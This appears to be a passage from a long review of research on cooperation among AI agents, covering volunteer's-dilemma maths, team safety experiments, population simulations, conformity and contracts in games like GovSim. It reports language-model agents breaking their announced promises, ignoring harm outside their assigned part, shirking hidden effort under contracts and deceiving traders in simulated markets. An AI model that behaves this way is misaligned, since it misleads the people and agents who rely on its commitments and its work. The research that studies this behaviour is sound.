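The next table shows the λ that an agent needs when a majority must postpone, depending on what it believes about the others.

| Number of other agents | Each postpones with a 50% chance | Each postpones with a 40% chance | Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely |
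|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 15 million | 0.4995 |

In the first case, the expected number of contributors is at the threshold. The chance that one agent's contribution decides the outcome shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but the benefit to others grows in proportion to n, so agents in larger groups need less concern for others.

At 40%, the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. With a thousand other agents, it is about 3 in 100 billion, and no λ up to 1 is close to enough. Even a perfect altruist would not be making a mistake by running its job, since the server will crash anyway. If every agent reasons this way, each is correct, and the server crashes. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) point out in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that whenever a group needs more than one contributor, nobody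 contributing is an equilibrium. This remains true at any λ, because a lone contributor achieves nothing.

Nöldeke and Peña proved that when players are selfish and the threshold stays fixed as the group grows, larger groups are less likely to succeed, even in the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike. If six contributors are needed and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 have some chance of succeeding, but in a group of 23 nobody contributes.

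A tiny amount of concern can prevent this collapse. With λ = 0.01 added to their example, a group of 23 has an equilibrium in which it succeeds 68% of the time, and a group of 100 has one in which it succeeds 80%. But the agents still have to expect each other to contribute, because there is still an equilibrium in which nobody does.

Agents that always contribute can discourage others from contributing by making their help unnecessary, or encourage them by making the target look reachable. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) simulated groups of six in which some members were AI agents with fixed behaviour and the rest copied whichever players did best. When the group needed one or three contributors, adding enough cooperative AI agents led the others to stop contributing. When it needed five, adding them led the others to contribute more.

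#### Voting for other people's benefit

Agents are rarely certain how likely the others are to contribute. The last column of the table assumes an agent has no idea, which makes its chance of being pivotal exactly 1/n. The benefit to others grows in proportion to n, so the two effects cancel and the λ the agent needs levels off at c/b, or 0.5.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan made this argument about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). One vote has a tiny chance of deciding a large election, and doubling the number of voters roughly halves that chance. A selfish person therefore has almost no reason to vote. But if the better candidate would improve life for the whole population, the expected benefit of a vote to other people doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. Someone who cares a little about each of those people can have a good reason to vote in an election of any size.

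The argument works only if the result is in doubt. An agent that is sure the rate of postponing is between 45% and 55% needs a λ of only about 0.05 in a large group, but one that is sure it is between 30% and 40% gives up. An honest forecast of a close result could therefore have more effect than a large increase in concern, while a forecast of failure could cause the failure.

### Promises and rotas

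Agents can do better than relying on a forecast if they communicate to settle who will act. Archetti describes how Florida scrub jays take turns watching for predators, with little overlap. If agents keep a similar rota for reporting faults, the agent on duty knows that no other agent will report them.

Promises are less reliable than a rota if agents can break them freely. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in six one-shot games, one of which was the volunteer's dilemma. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose privately. Across all six games, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and the rate was nearly the same in groups of three and five. However, the researchers wrote the announcements, and a model may be more likely to break a promise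 it didn't choose to make.

Breaking a promise is sometimes harmless in the volunteer's dilemma. If two agents have promised to report the fault, one can back out and save its user a minute without harming anyone. But if both back out, nobody reports it. The agents then have the same problem as before they promised, except that now they have to guess who will keep their promise.

Expectations matter for people too. In the collective-risk dilemma, a group that misses its target faces some probability of disaster. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people reach the target mostly when the probability of disaster is high, and that communication affects how often they succeed. Researchers have since tried similar games with language models.

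### Developers who must agree on safety rules

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses a threshold game to model the people who develop AI, not AI agents. Each of 100 simulated researchers either gives up some payoff to follow a proposed ethical norm or ignores it. They work in groups of up to 20, and if too few members follow the norm, everyone in the group risks a loss. Researchers tend to copy those who are doing better.

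Cooperation spread most easily in small groups, especially when it required little sacrifice and researchers thought failure was likely and serious. A researcher working alone guarantees success by cooperating, but in a very large group, one person's choice has almost no effect on whether the group succeeds, so those who ignore the norm do better by avoiding the sacrifice. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore suggest seeking agreement within individual labs or professional organisations, on a few modest rules at a time, instead of starting with a universal code.

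This advice assumes that each group suffers only from its own failures. That may be true of a lab's reputation, but a serious AI accident could harm people everywhere. In that case, splitting developers into small groups wouldn't reduce the number who have to cooperate. The simulated researchers care only about their own payoffs. If they put even a little weight on everyone else's losses, their motive to cooperate would grow with the group and work against the effect LaCroix and Mohseni found.

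### Who checks the whole system?

Diekmann connected the volunteer's dilemma to "diffusion of responsibility", a term from the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1960s research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents that share a goal.

Their main task was to build a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The safety score was the share of those 28 patients that the program selected for treatment.

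Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, with one manager and eight coders who each built a part. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the score of the basic team, in which coders couldn't message each other.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and safety document |
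|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +19 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote and shared it before dividing up the work.

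Another language model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Agents in the basic teams noticed harm in only about 27% of runs, and some of them left the problem alone because it was outside their part of the work. Averaged over the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. This adjustment can't prove that those behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers only observed them. But they assigned the safety leads at random, so the improvement in teams that had one can be attributed to the leads.

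Two of the unsuccessful arrangements are especially relevant to building concern into every agent. In one, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it found, wherever it was. In the other, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, which can't help if no agent runs the test that would reveal a problem. Neither arrangement reliably closed the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't either, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

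The safety lead worked better because one agent was assigned the test and had the authority to act on the result. Group chat worked nearly as well for Mythos Preview but did not help Opus 4.6. It let agents discuss who should check the program without requiring anyone to do it. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a related result, that when agents decide in sequence and each has a meaningful say, more than one of them will sometimes be responsible.

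The safety document, by contrast, barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious about their own parts.

Diffusion of responsibility explained less in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. A single agent scored 12 points higher than a team on average, and adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing removed only about a sixth of the gap. A safety lead alone added less than 2 points to the team's score, while a lead and a document together added 8.5. Mythos Preview, which had by far the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points.

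In a third task, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that another language model judged less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the teams' ethics score above the single agent's.

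## Hundreds of language-model agents: does prosociality survive, and how many need it?

The teams that built sepsis programs and wrote consulting proposals had at most twelve members, all working on one job. Assistants that share a public service could number in the hundreds, come from several developers and work for users who have never met. Even if a developer makes its assistants considerate, users still choose which model to run and what to tell it, and they may switch if considerate assistants get less for them.

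*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well groups of up to 256 agents do with different shares of prosocial members, and then simulates users who copy whoever earns more.

### Strategies written in advance

Asking hundreds of language-model agents for a decision in every round would be slow and expensive, so Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies beforehand. Each model described a strategy in plain English and then turned the description into a short program that played the games. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies with a Collective attitude and 512 with a Selfish one, or 9,216 in all. The Collective prompts asked for an "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial" strategy, and the Selfish prompts asked for an "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested"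 or "selfish" one.

The public goods game uses the same doubled pool of credits as before. In the threshold game, everyone receives two units if at least half the agents give up one each. In the commons game, each agent takes either a modest share of a regrowing stock or twice as much. Games last 20 rounds, and agents see how many others cooperated in earlier rounds but not which ones.

To see what the attitudes meant in practice, Willis and colleagues ran every program against all possible sequences of the other players' moves in a shorter four-player game. The table shows the share of cooperative moves.

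| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Threshold | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

An attitude is an instruction, so it doesn't correspond to any particular λ. The models also interpreted the same attitude differently. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical Collective strategy kept contributing only if all three other players had just contributed, while for the other two models one other contributor was usually enough. The exact word mattered too, since in the commons all three models responded to "collective" with strategies that were closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective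 strategies.

### Every mixture, from 4 agents to 256

The researchers then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from each model's strategies, in every possible mixture of the two attitudes. They made 200 random draws for each mixture and scored total welfare from 0% for the worst result the game allows to 100% for the best.

In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of Collective members fell to around 40%. GPT groups with a Selfish majority scored close to zero. Gemini groups did well even when every member was Selfish, largely because Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely to contribute in the first round, and others contributed in return.

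The threshold game needs contributions from only half the group, and groups did best when about half their members were Collective. Claude groups needed about 40% Collective agents to reach high welfare, GPT groups 45% and Gemini groups 50%. Beyond that, Collective agents gave more than the group could use. When most members were Selfish, results got worse more quickly in larger groups.

In the commons, groups made up entirely of Collective agents did well at every size with Claude or GPT. With Gemini, groups of four did well with every mixture of agents, but groups of 64 reached only 50% even when every agent was Collective. So large groups of prosocial agents can do well, but a developer can't infer that from tests on groups of four.

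### When users copy whoever earns more

For the second part, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups. The user then compared earnings with one other random user and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability that depended on the difference. A few random changes kept any option from disappearing permanently. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

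| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% for the threshold game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. That baseline is above zero because the worst possible result is for 31 agents to contribute and fall one short. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with GPT's Selfish agents, which scored close to zero when they played among themselves.

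This happened even though users had only a modest preference for higher earnings. Earnings ranged from 0 to 1, and the largest possible gap raised the chance of copying from 50% to 73%.

#### Why group size matters so much

Suppose half the users run a Collective agent that contributes in the first round and continues only while everybody else does, much like Gemini's typical one. The rest run an agent that never contributes. Over 20 rounds of the doubled pool, they earn on average:

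| Group size | Chance that a Collective agent's partners are all Collective | Collective earnings | Selfish earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| 64 | 1 in 9 billion billion | 20.0 | 21.0 |

Members of an all-Collective group earn 40 credits each, about twice what anyone else gets. When groups have four members, all-Collective groups form often enough to make up for the credits that Collective agents lose to Selfish ones in mixed groups. When groups have 64 members, they never form, because every group has nearly the same mix of agents as the whole population. A more forgiving rule wouldn't help the Collective agents. If they kept contributing whenever a quarter of the group did, the Selfish agents in a group of 64 could benefit without contributing and earn nearly one credit more than them in every round.

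Willis and colleagues think Collective agents likely survived in the small groups because of this effect, which biologists call group selection. It wasn't enough for them to survive in the threshold game. They contributed more than necessary there, so an agent that stopped contributing usually earned more without causing a failure.

The temptation also grows with group size, modestly in the public goods game and more steeply in the commons. In the commons, the weight needed to deter an agent from a single greedy harvest early in the game rises from about 0.62 for four agents to 0.98 for 64.

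Collective agents survived in small groups largely because selection was weak. With no selection, random changes would leave their share at 50%, so shares of 40% and 56% mean that selection had little effect. When users were made four times as sensitive to earnings, the Collective share fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the commons. Welfare in the commons still rose to 94%, because 87% of users ended up with Gemini's Selfish agents, which manage a small commons well. That result depends at least as much on how Gemini interprets "selfish" as on concern for others.

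In groups of 64, no setting produced a good outcome. Even when users were a quarter as sensitive to earnings, the Collective share reached at most 36% and welfare at most 26%.

#### A larger population is not a larger group

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* seems to point the other way, since the more cooperative model won in the larger population. Five models made live decisions in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units, and the group had to contribute 120 units over ten rounds or risk losing whatever its members had kept. The researchers then used the measured earnings to calculate which model would spread by imitation.

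In a population of six, the winner was Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped the last payment. When the risk of disaster was 90%, populations selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that played in random groups of six, the winner at medium and high risk was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its fair share. The winner changed at a population of only seven or eight.

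The two studies are compatible because they increased different things. When the whole population is one group, everyone faces the same group outcome, so whoever contributed least is always the richest, even after causing a disaster. With several groups, members of a successful group can earn more than a free rider whose group failed. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and made the groups larger, which removed the differences between groups. Adding users to a service that keeps them in small, separate pools should therefore do much less harm than putting them all in one pool.

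Prosociality also depends on whether users copy successful individuals or successful groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed into defection when prompts were selected for individual success, while selection between groups kept the prompts prosocial.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that cooperative play reflects concern at all. A model that habitually pays its share looks like one with a high λ until the situation changes. Four of the five models still paid in about as much when the risk of disaster was zero, although the money helped nobody. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk, but still paid their full share when the risk was 10%.

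#### What the simulated users and agents couldn't do

The agents in Willis and colleagues' games were anonymous, couldn't communicate and couldn't rewrite their programs during a game. The models were small and ran at low reasoning effort, and agents chose between two actions on each move. The simulated users cared only about earnings, whereas real users have habits, switching costs and sometimes moral concerns. The researchers treat their results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast, and suggest adding reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do.

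Wu and Xiao (2026) found in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* that reputation and communication can fail as a population grows. In their simulations with simple rule-based agents, cooperation based on repaying a partner's past behaviour collapsed between 20 and 40 agents, because randomly paired agents no longer met again often enough. Gossip had a similar problem. When each victim of bad behaviour told four others, relevant gossip was available for 75% of later decisions in a small population, but only 1.3% in a population a hundred times larger. A public record kept the share of decisions with relevant information near 93%.

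The same thing happened with language models. In a population of 8, gossip led agents to punish a known defector ten times. In a population of 64, it influenced none of 945 decisions, because the news never reached the agents who were deciding, not because they were unwilling to punish.

### How many agents does it take to ruin a group, or save it?

Selection may remove some of a group's prosocial agents, and in the game with a target of 120 units, changing one agent can determine whether the group succeeds. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the five remaining Gemini agents contributed exactly their fair shares, which left nothing to make up for a contribution Qwen skipped. Claude Haiku and Grok 4.20 agents contributed more than their shares, so their groups could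 still reach the target with one Qwen agent. Even five Qwen agents succeeded in most games with the help of one Grok agent.

Other settings have a tipping point at a larger minority. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to work in shared factories to survive, and could also give each other resources or attack one another. When prompts removed benevolence from every agent, the population soon collapsed. The outcome changed abruptly when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence. But the researchers tested only steps of 25 percentage points, so the tipping point could differ considerably from 25%.

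More altruists aren't always better for the group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), an all-altruist population of language-model agents sustained a slow-growing resource the longest. When the resource grew quickly, populations with half as many altruists did better, except with larger models, where all-altruist populations still did best.

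#### Harmful agents in a market

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the size of the society and its mixture of agents, which none of the experiments above did. Its societies had between 100 and 2,000 agents, which exchanged messages over a social network and traded in one market for 30 simulated days. Harmful agents hyped an asset to sell it at a profit. The researchers counted a run as a collapse if harmful messages spread widely and the market also suffered a severe price distortion or shortage of buyers and sellers.

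Larger societies tolerated more harmful agents, but as a smaller share of the population. With 100 agents, half of the runs collapsed when about 5 agents (4.7%) were harmful. With 2,000 agents, half collapsed when 44 (2.2%) were harmful. Across the six sizes tested, the number of harmful agents needed to collapse half of the runs grew roughly as the society's size to the power 0.78. Doubling the society while keeping the number of harmful agents fixed reduced the damage by more than 40%.

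Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the share of harmful agents needed for a collapse by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents follow social information more closely barely changed that share. The type of manipulation mattered even more. A scheme that relied on promoters with a wide audience needed at most 1% of agents to cause a collapse, one that used fake orders needed 10% to 15%, and one that used fake trading volume never caused a collapse with up to 12% of agents.

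These percentages don't show what share of agents must be prosocial. The other 95% or more were ordinary traders with no special concern for anyone, and the harmful agents were trying to deceive those traders, which is worse than being selfish. Most of the agents also followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a small number. The downward trend still appeared with five other language models and without any language model.

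#### Cooperative agents that persuade the rest

A small minority of agents can also do good. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. They then placed copies of it, called seeds, in teams of untrained agents. Two teams played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each team's members argued, then voted on its move.

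One seed among four untrained teammates raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% of rounds. A team of five seeds cooperated in 95.6% of rounds. The next table gives results for larger teams in two scenarios, a trade dispute and a request for computing time, with five runs of each.

| Seeds in the team | Team of 5 (trade / computing) | Team of 10 | Team of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% / 38% | 40% / 42% | 52% / 60% |
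| 1 | 36% / 80% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 98% |
| 2 | 72% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

One seed in a team of fifteen was enough to raise cooperation, although part of the rise came from larger teams being more cooperative to begin with. Seeds influenced their teammates mostly through arguments. When the researchers let a seed state its vote but not its reasons, cooperation in teams of five fell from 62% to 38%. After they replaced three seeds with untrained agents, the team still cooperated in 82.5% of rounds.

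Persuasion is easier in this game than it would be among assistants with different users, because points go to the team and an agent that votes to cooperate doesn't fall behind its teammates. In a public goods game where each agent decided its own contribution, one seed raised the untrained agents' contributions by about 12%, and four seeds raised them by 25%.

Persuasion was also slower when agents met in pairs. Hsing and colleagues simulated a world of 100 agents that traded sugar and spice, and measured how often encounters between two untrained agents led to a trade late in the run. The rate was 18% without seeds. It fell to 10% with 20% seeds, then rose to 30% with 40% seeds and 55% with 50% seeds. Agents whose early offers failed became more pessimistic and more selfish, and a few seeds couldn't reach enough agents before that happened.

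#### Why the answers differ

The seed experiment suggests that one prosocial agent in fifteen can be enough, while Willis and colleagues' groups often needed 40% or more. The main difference is that the seed agents could talk, and an agent that can address the whole team has much more influence than one that can only set an example by cooperating.

The results conflict more sharply over group size. One seed had more effect in a team of 15 than in a team of 5, but in *WolfSociety* a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage as the society grew. Reach probably explains this too. A seed's argument reaches every teammate, however many there are, whereas a harmful trader starts with its own contacts and a fixed budget. Market size alone can't explain the drop in damage, which was about as fast whether or not the researchers deepened the market as they added agents.

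If the agents in an open system are easily persuaded to cooperate, a few bad agents can persuade them to defect. Hsing and colleagues also trained a seed to argue for defection, and when they put it among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### Agents that follow the majority

Agents don't need a persuader to abandon their own preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 identical agents a choice between two positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. One random agent at a time saw what all the others supported and chose again. There were no arguments and no rewards. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of positions, most of them political, and found that nearly all the results fit one formula:

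**chance of choosing the first position = ½ × [1 + tanh(C(m + B))]**

Here m is the share of the group that supports the first position minus the share that supports the second. B is the model's own bias, C is the strength of its conformity, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If C is above 1 and the bias is small enough, a group that starts with a large enough majority against the bias keeps a majority against it.

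A preference can be quite strong and still be small enough. By this formula, when C is 2, a group can get stuck on the position its members like less even if each member would choose the preferred position up to 74% of the time in an evenly split group. When C is 3, the limit is 93%.

More than 60% of the pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group changed its position and kept the new one after those agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's position only while they were present. In some other cases, fewer than 10% were enough for a lasting change. Tests with 20 to 500 agents suggest that larger groups are slightly more vulnerable, because the bias weakens as the list of other opinions gets longer.

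The researchers call these outcomes misaligned because they contradict what the same agents choose when they start evenly split, not because the positions are harmful. Conformity would also help preserve a considerate norm that most agents already follow. But agents that each prefer to be considerate could settle into inconsiderate behaviour if enough of them began that way.

The share of agents needed to tip such a group varies. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had populations of language-model agents settle on a shared word, then added a minority that always used another. For one pair of words, a few percent of the population could switch the group from one word to the other, but the reverse switch took a majority. The required share also changed with population size, but levelled off once the population was large.

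#### Does a test on one agent predict the group?

A developer would normally measure an agent's disposition by testing it alone or with a few others. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* how such a test can mislead. Their agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate far larger populations than they could run directly.

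They compared the word an agent preferred before any meetings with the word the population settled on, for four models and eleven pairs of words. Sometimes the group exaggerated the individual preference. In other cases, agents with no preference reliably produced a group that had one, or the group settled on the word its members had initially liked less. For "her" and "his", individual agents had almost the same tendencies across all four models, but the populations settled on "her" with two models and "his" with the other two.

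Chance mattered less as the population grew. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, 60% of groups of 3 settled on the favoured word, compared with 72% of groups of 10, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Flint and colleagues stress that this kind of bias is not the same as a conflict with human values, and choosing between words is very different from choosing between one's own user and a stranger. It is still unknown whether a model's λ shifts with group size in the same way. Word preferences, however, can shift even in very small groups. For one pair of words, agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred one option when alone, and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it.

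## Fishing agents with contracts: can rules replace concern?

Users may drop considerate agents for selfish ones that earn more. An obvious alternative to relying on concern is a contract, in which the agents agree on a rule and a program overrules or fines any agent that breaks it. Huang and colleagues argue that agents need built-in concern as well as contracts. They tested this argument in two-player games and in a simulated fishery called GovSim.

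### The fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, for all 12 months.

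Each ton left in the lake becomes two tons for all five agents to share, so the fishery works much like the doubled pool of credits. Suppose one agent takes an extra ton, and all five then cut their next catch by 0.4 tons each to refill the lake. The agent still gains 0.6 tons overall, while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them. Deterring the agent therefore takes a λ of 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, and in larger groups this figure would rise towards 0.5.

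Most of the models available in 2024 did badly, although their instructions didn't encourage greed. In the fishery and two similar settings, more than half of them emptied the resource within two months on average. The best, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Piatti and colleagues blame weak reasoning about long-term effects more than selfishness. Agents lasted longer when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

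Newer models still vary a lot. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found that groups of Qwen3-32B agents lasted 12 months in all five runs. In *Theory of Scene*, agents running the more recent Qwen3.5-35B couldn't talk to each other, and with a standard prompt they kept the fishery going for less than half of the 12 months on average. A prompt that led each agent to work out a fair division of the catch raised that average to 99% of the 12 months. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in a commons with unequal power, and some that answered questions about sustainable harvesting almost perfectly still depleted the shared resource early.

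### What a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover everything that affects the result. In Huang and colleagues' example, two firms' AI agents collaborate on a software project. Each agent can work hard, do the minimum, or defect by contributing nothing while still benefiting from the project. A contract can ban defection because everyone can see whether an agent contributed. But if nobody can see how hard an agent worked, the contract has to treat hard work and minimum effort alike.

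The table shows one set of payoffs that fits the rules Huang and colleagues used to build their experimental games. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent works hard | Second agent does the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works hard | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| First agent does the minimum | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Without a contract, two selfish agents both defect and get −2 each. With defection banned, they can reach an equilibrium where one works hard and the other does the minimum, for a total of 19. The best total is 20, when both work hard. If one of them then slacks off, it gains 2 and its partner loses 3, so reaching 20 requires a λ of 2/3. The ban prevents nearly all of the damage, but only quite considerate agents would both keep working hard.

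A different contract could reach 20 without anyone observing effort. If each agent had to give 40% of its payoff to the other, both would have the same incentives as agents with λ = 2/3, as under Willis and colleagues' reward exchange. But the payoffs in the table include the cost of effort, which is hard to measure if effort is hidden. The agents in the experiments couldn't try this because their enforced contracts could transfer only fixed numbers of points, not shares of a payoff.

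### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

In the general argument, a contract has to apply the same rule in all the situations that its terms don't distinguish, even if those situations call for different actions. Huang and colleagues assume that under every rule the designer could choose, there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents.

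From this assumption they prove that every such rule loses some welfare on average. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If the best outcome isn't an equilibrium, any equilibrium that selfish agents reach must be worse, and a loss that occurs with some probability lowers the average.

So the real issue is when the assumption holds. It doesn't follow merely from a contract using one rule for situations that call for different actions. A fixed charge per ton of fish is a single rule, for example, but agents can respond to it by catching more in good months than in bad ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in two cases:

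- An agent can profit from a defection that leaves the same evidence as cooperation. Any fine or reward then applies equally to both and makes no difference to the choice.
- The largest penalty the contract can impose is smaller than the gain from defecting.

Those who argue that agents need concern for others even when they have contracts accept that the argument fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when payments can be as large as necessary and depend on the right outcome. According to *CoopEval* (2026), if contracts can cover every action, some kinds of contract rule out any outcome below the highest total payoff, though they may divide that total very unequally.

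The theorem also allows the loss to be tiny. It guarantees only that the loss is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest possible shortfall from the best outcome. In the software example, the ban on defection can leave a shortfall of 1 point out of 20.

The other half of the argument is that agents with enough concern have no reason to leave the best outcome, whatever the contract omits. The agents must know which situation they are in, even though the contract's terms don't distinguish it from others. They must also settle on the best equilibrium, since worse ones may remain. Huang and colleagues prove that adding concern never destabilises a best outcome that selfish agents would already have maintained, if all the agents have similar levels of concern.

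Huang and colleagues claimed in their preprint's abstract that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss, but changed "realistic" to "common" in the conference abstract. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes them as proving that no mechanism can eliminate the loss under incomplete contracts, which is stronger than what they proved.

### Short games with hidden effort

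Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The games were prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, presented as business decisions about AI safety. Half also included a hidden choice between high and low effort.

Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some had neither instruction. They played without a contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with a contract that another model turned into a program and enforced. The table shows how often they reached the best possible outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

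| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

In the prisoner's dilemma with enforced contracts and a hidden choice of effort, the gap between prosocial and selfish agents was about 60 percentage points. Without the hidden choice, it was 16 points and not statistically significant. The stag hunt gave similar gaps of 68 and 16 points. These results are good evidence that hidden effort was the problem. Selfish agents under enforced contracts chose the cooperative action in 82% of the prisoner's dilemmas with this hidden choice, but they often put in low effort.

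The 60 points measure how often agents reached the exact best outcome, so a game that ends with 19 points out of 20 counts as a failure. Reading the 60 points as lost payoff would overstate the losses, though they are still large. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

The middle row of the table is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that agents must be prosocial. Agents given no instruction about whose payoff to maximise rarely reached the best outcome without an agreement, but usually did after making an unenforced one, and enforcement did not improve the results further. The prompt may explain part of this, because at least one version told agents to honour their commitment. But agents told to maximise their own payoff reached the best outcome in only 10% of games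 with unenforced agreements, so contracts fell far short mainly with selfish agents.

#### How much do the models care?

Huang and colleagues estimated each model's concern from its choices in the simpler games, played with no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. They assumed that a model usually, but not always, picks the option it values most, and looked for the levels of concern and consistency that best explained its choices. The table converts their estimates to λ.

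| Model | Their estimate | λ | 95% interval for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| GPT-4o | at least 4.10 | at least 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.91 or more |
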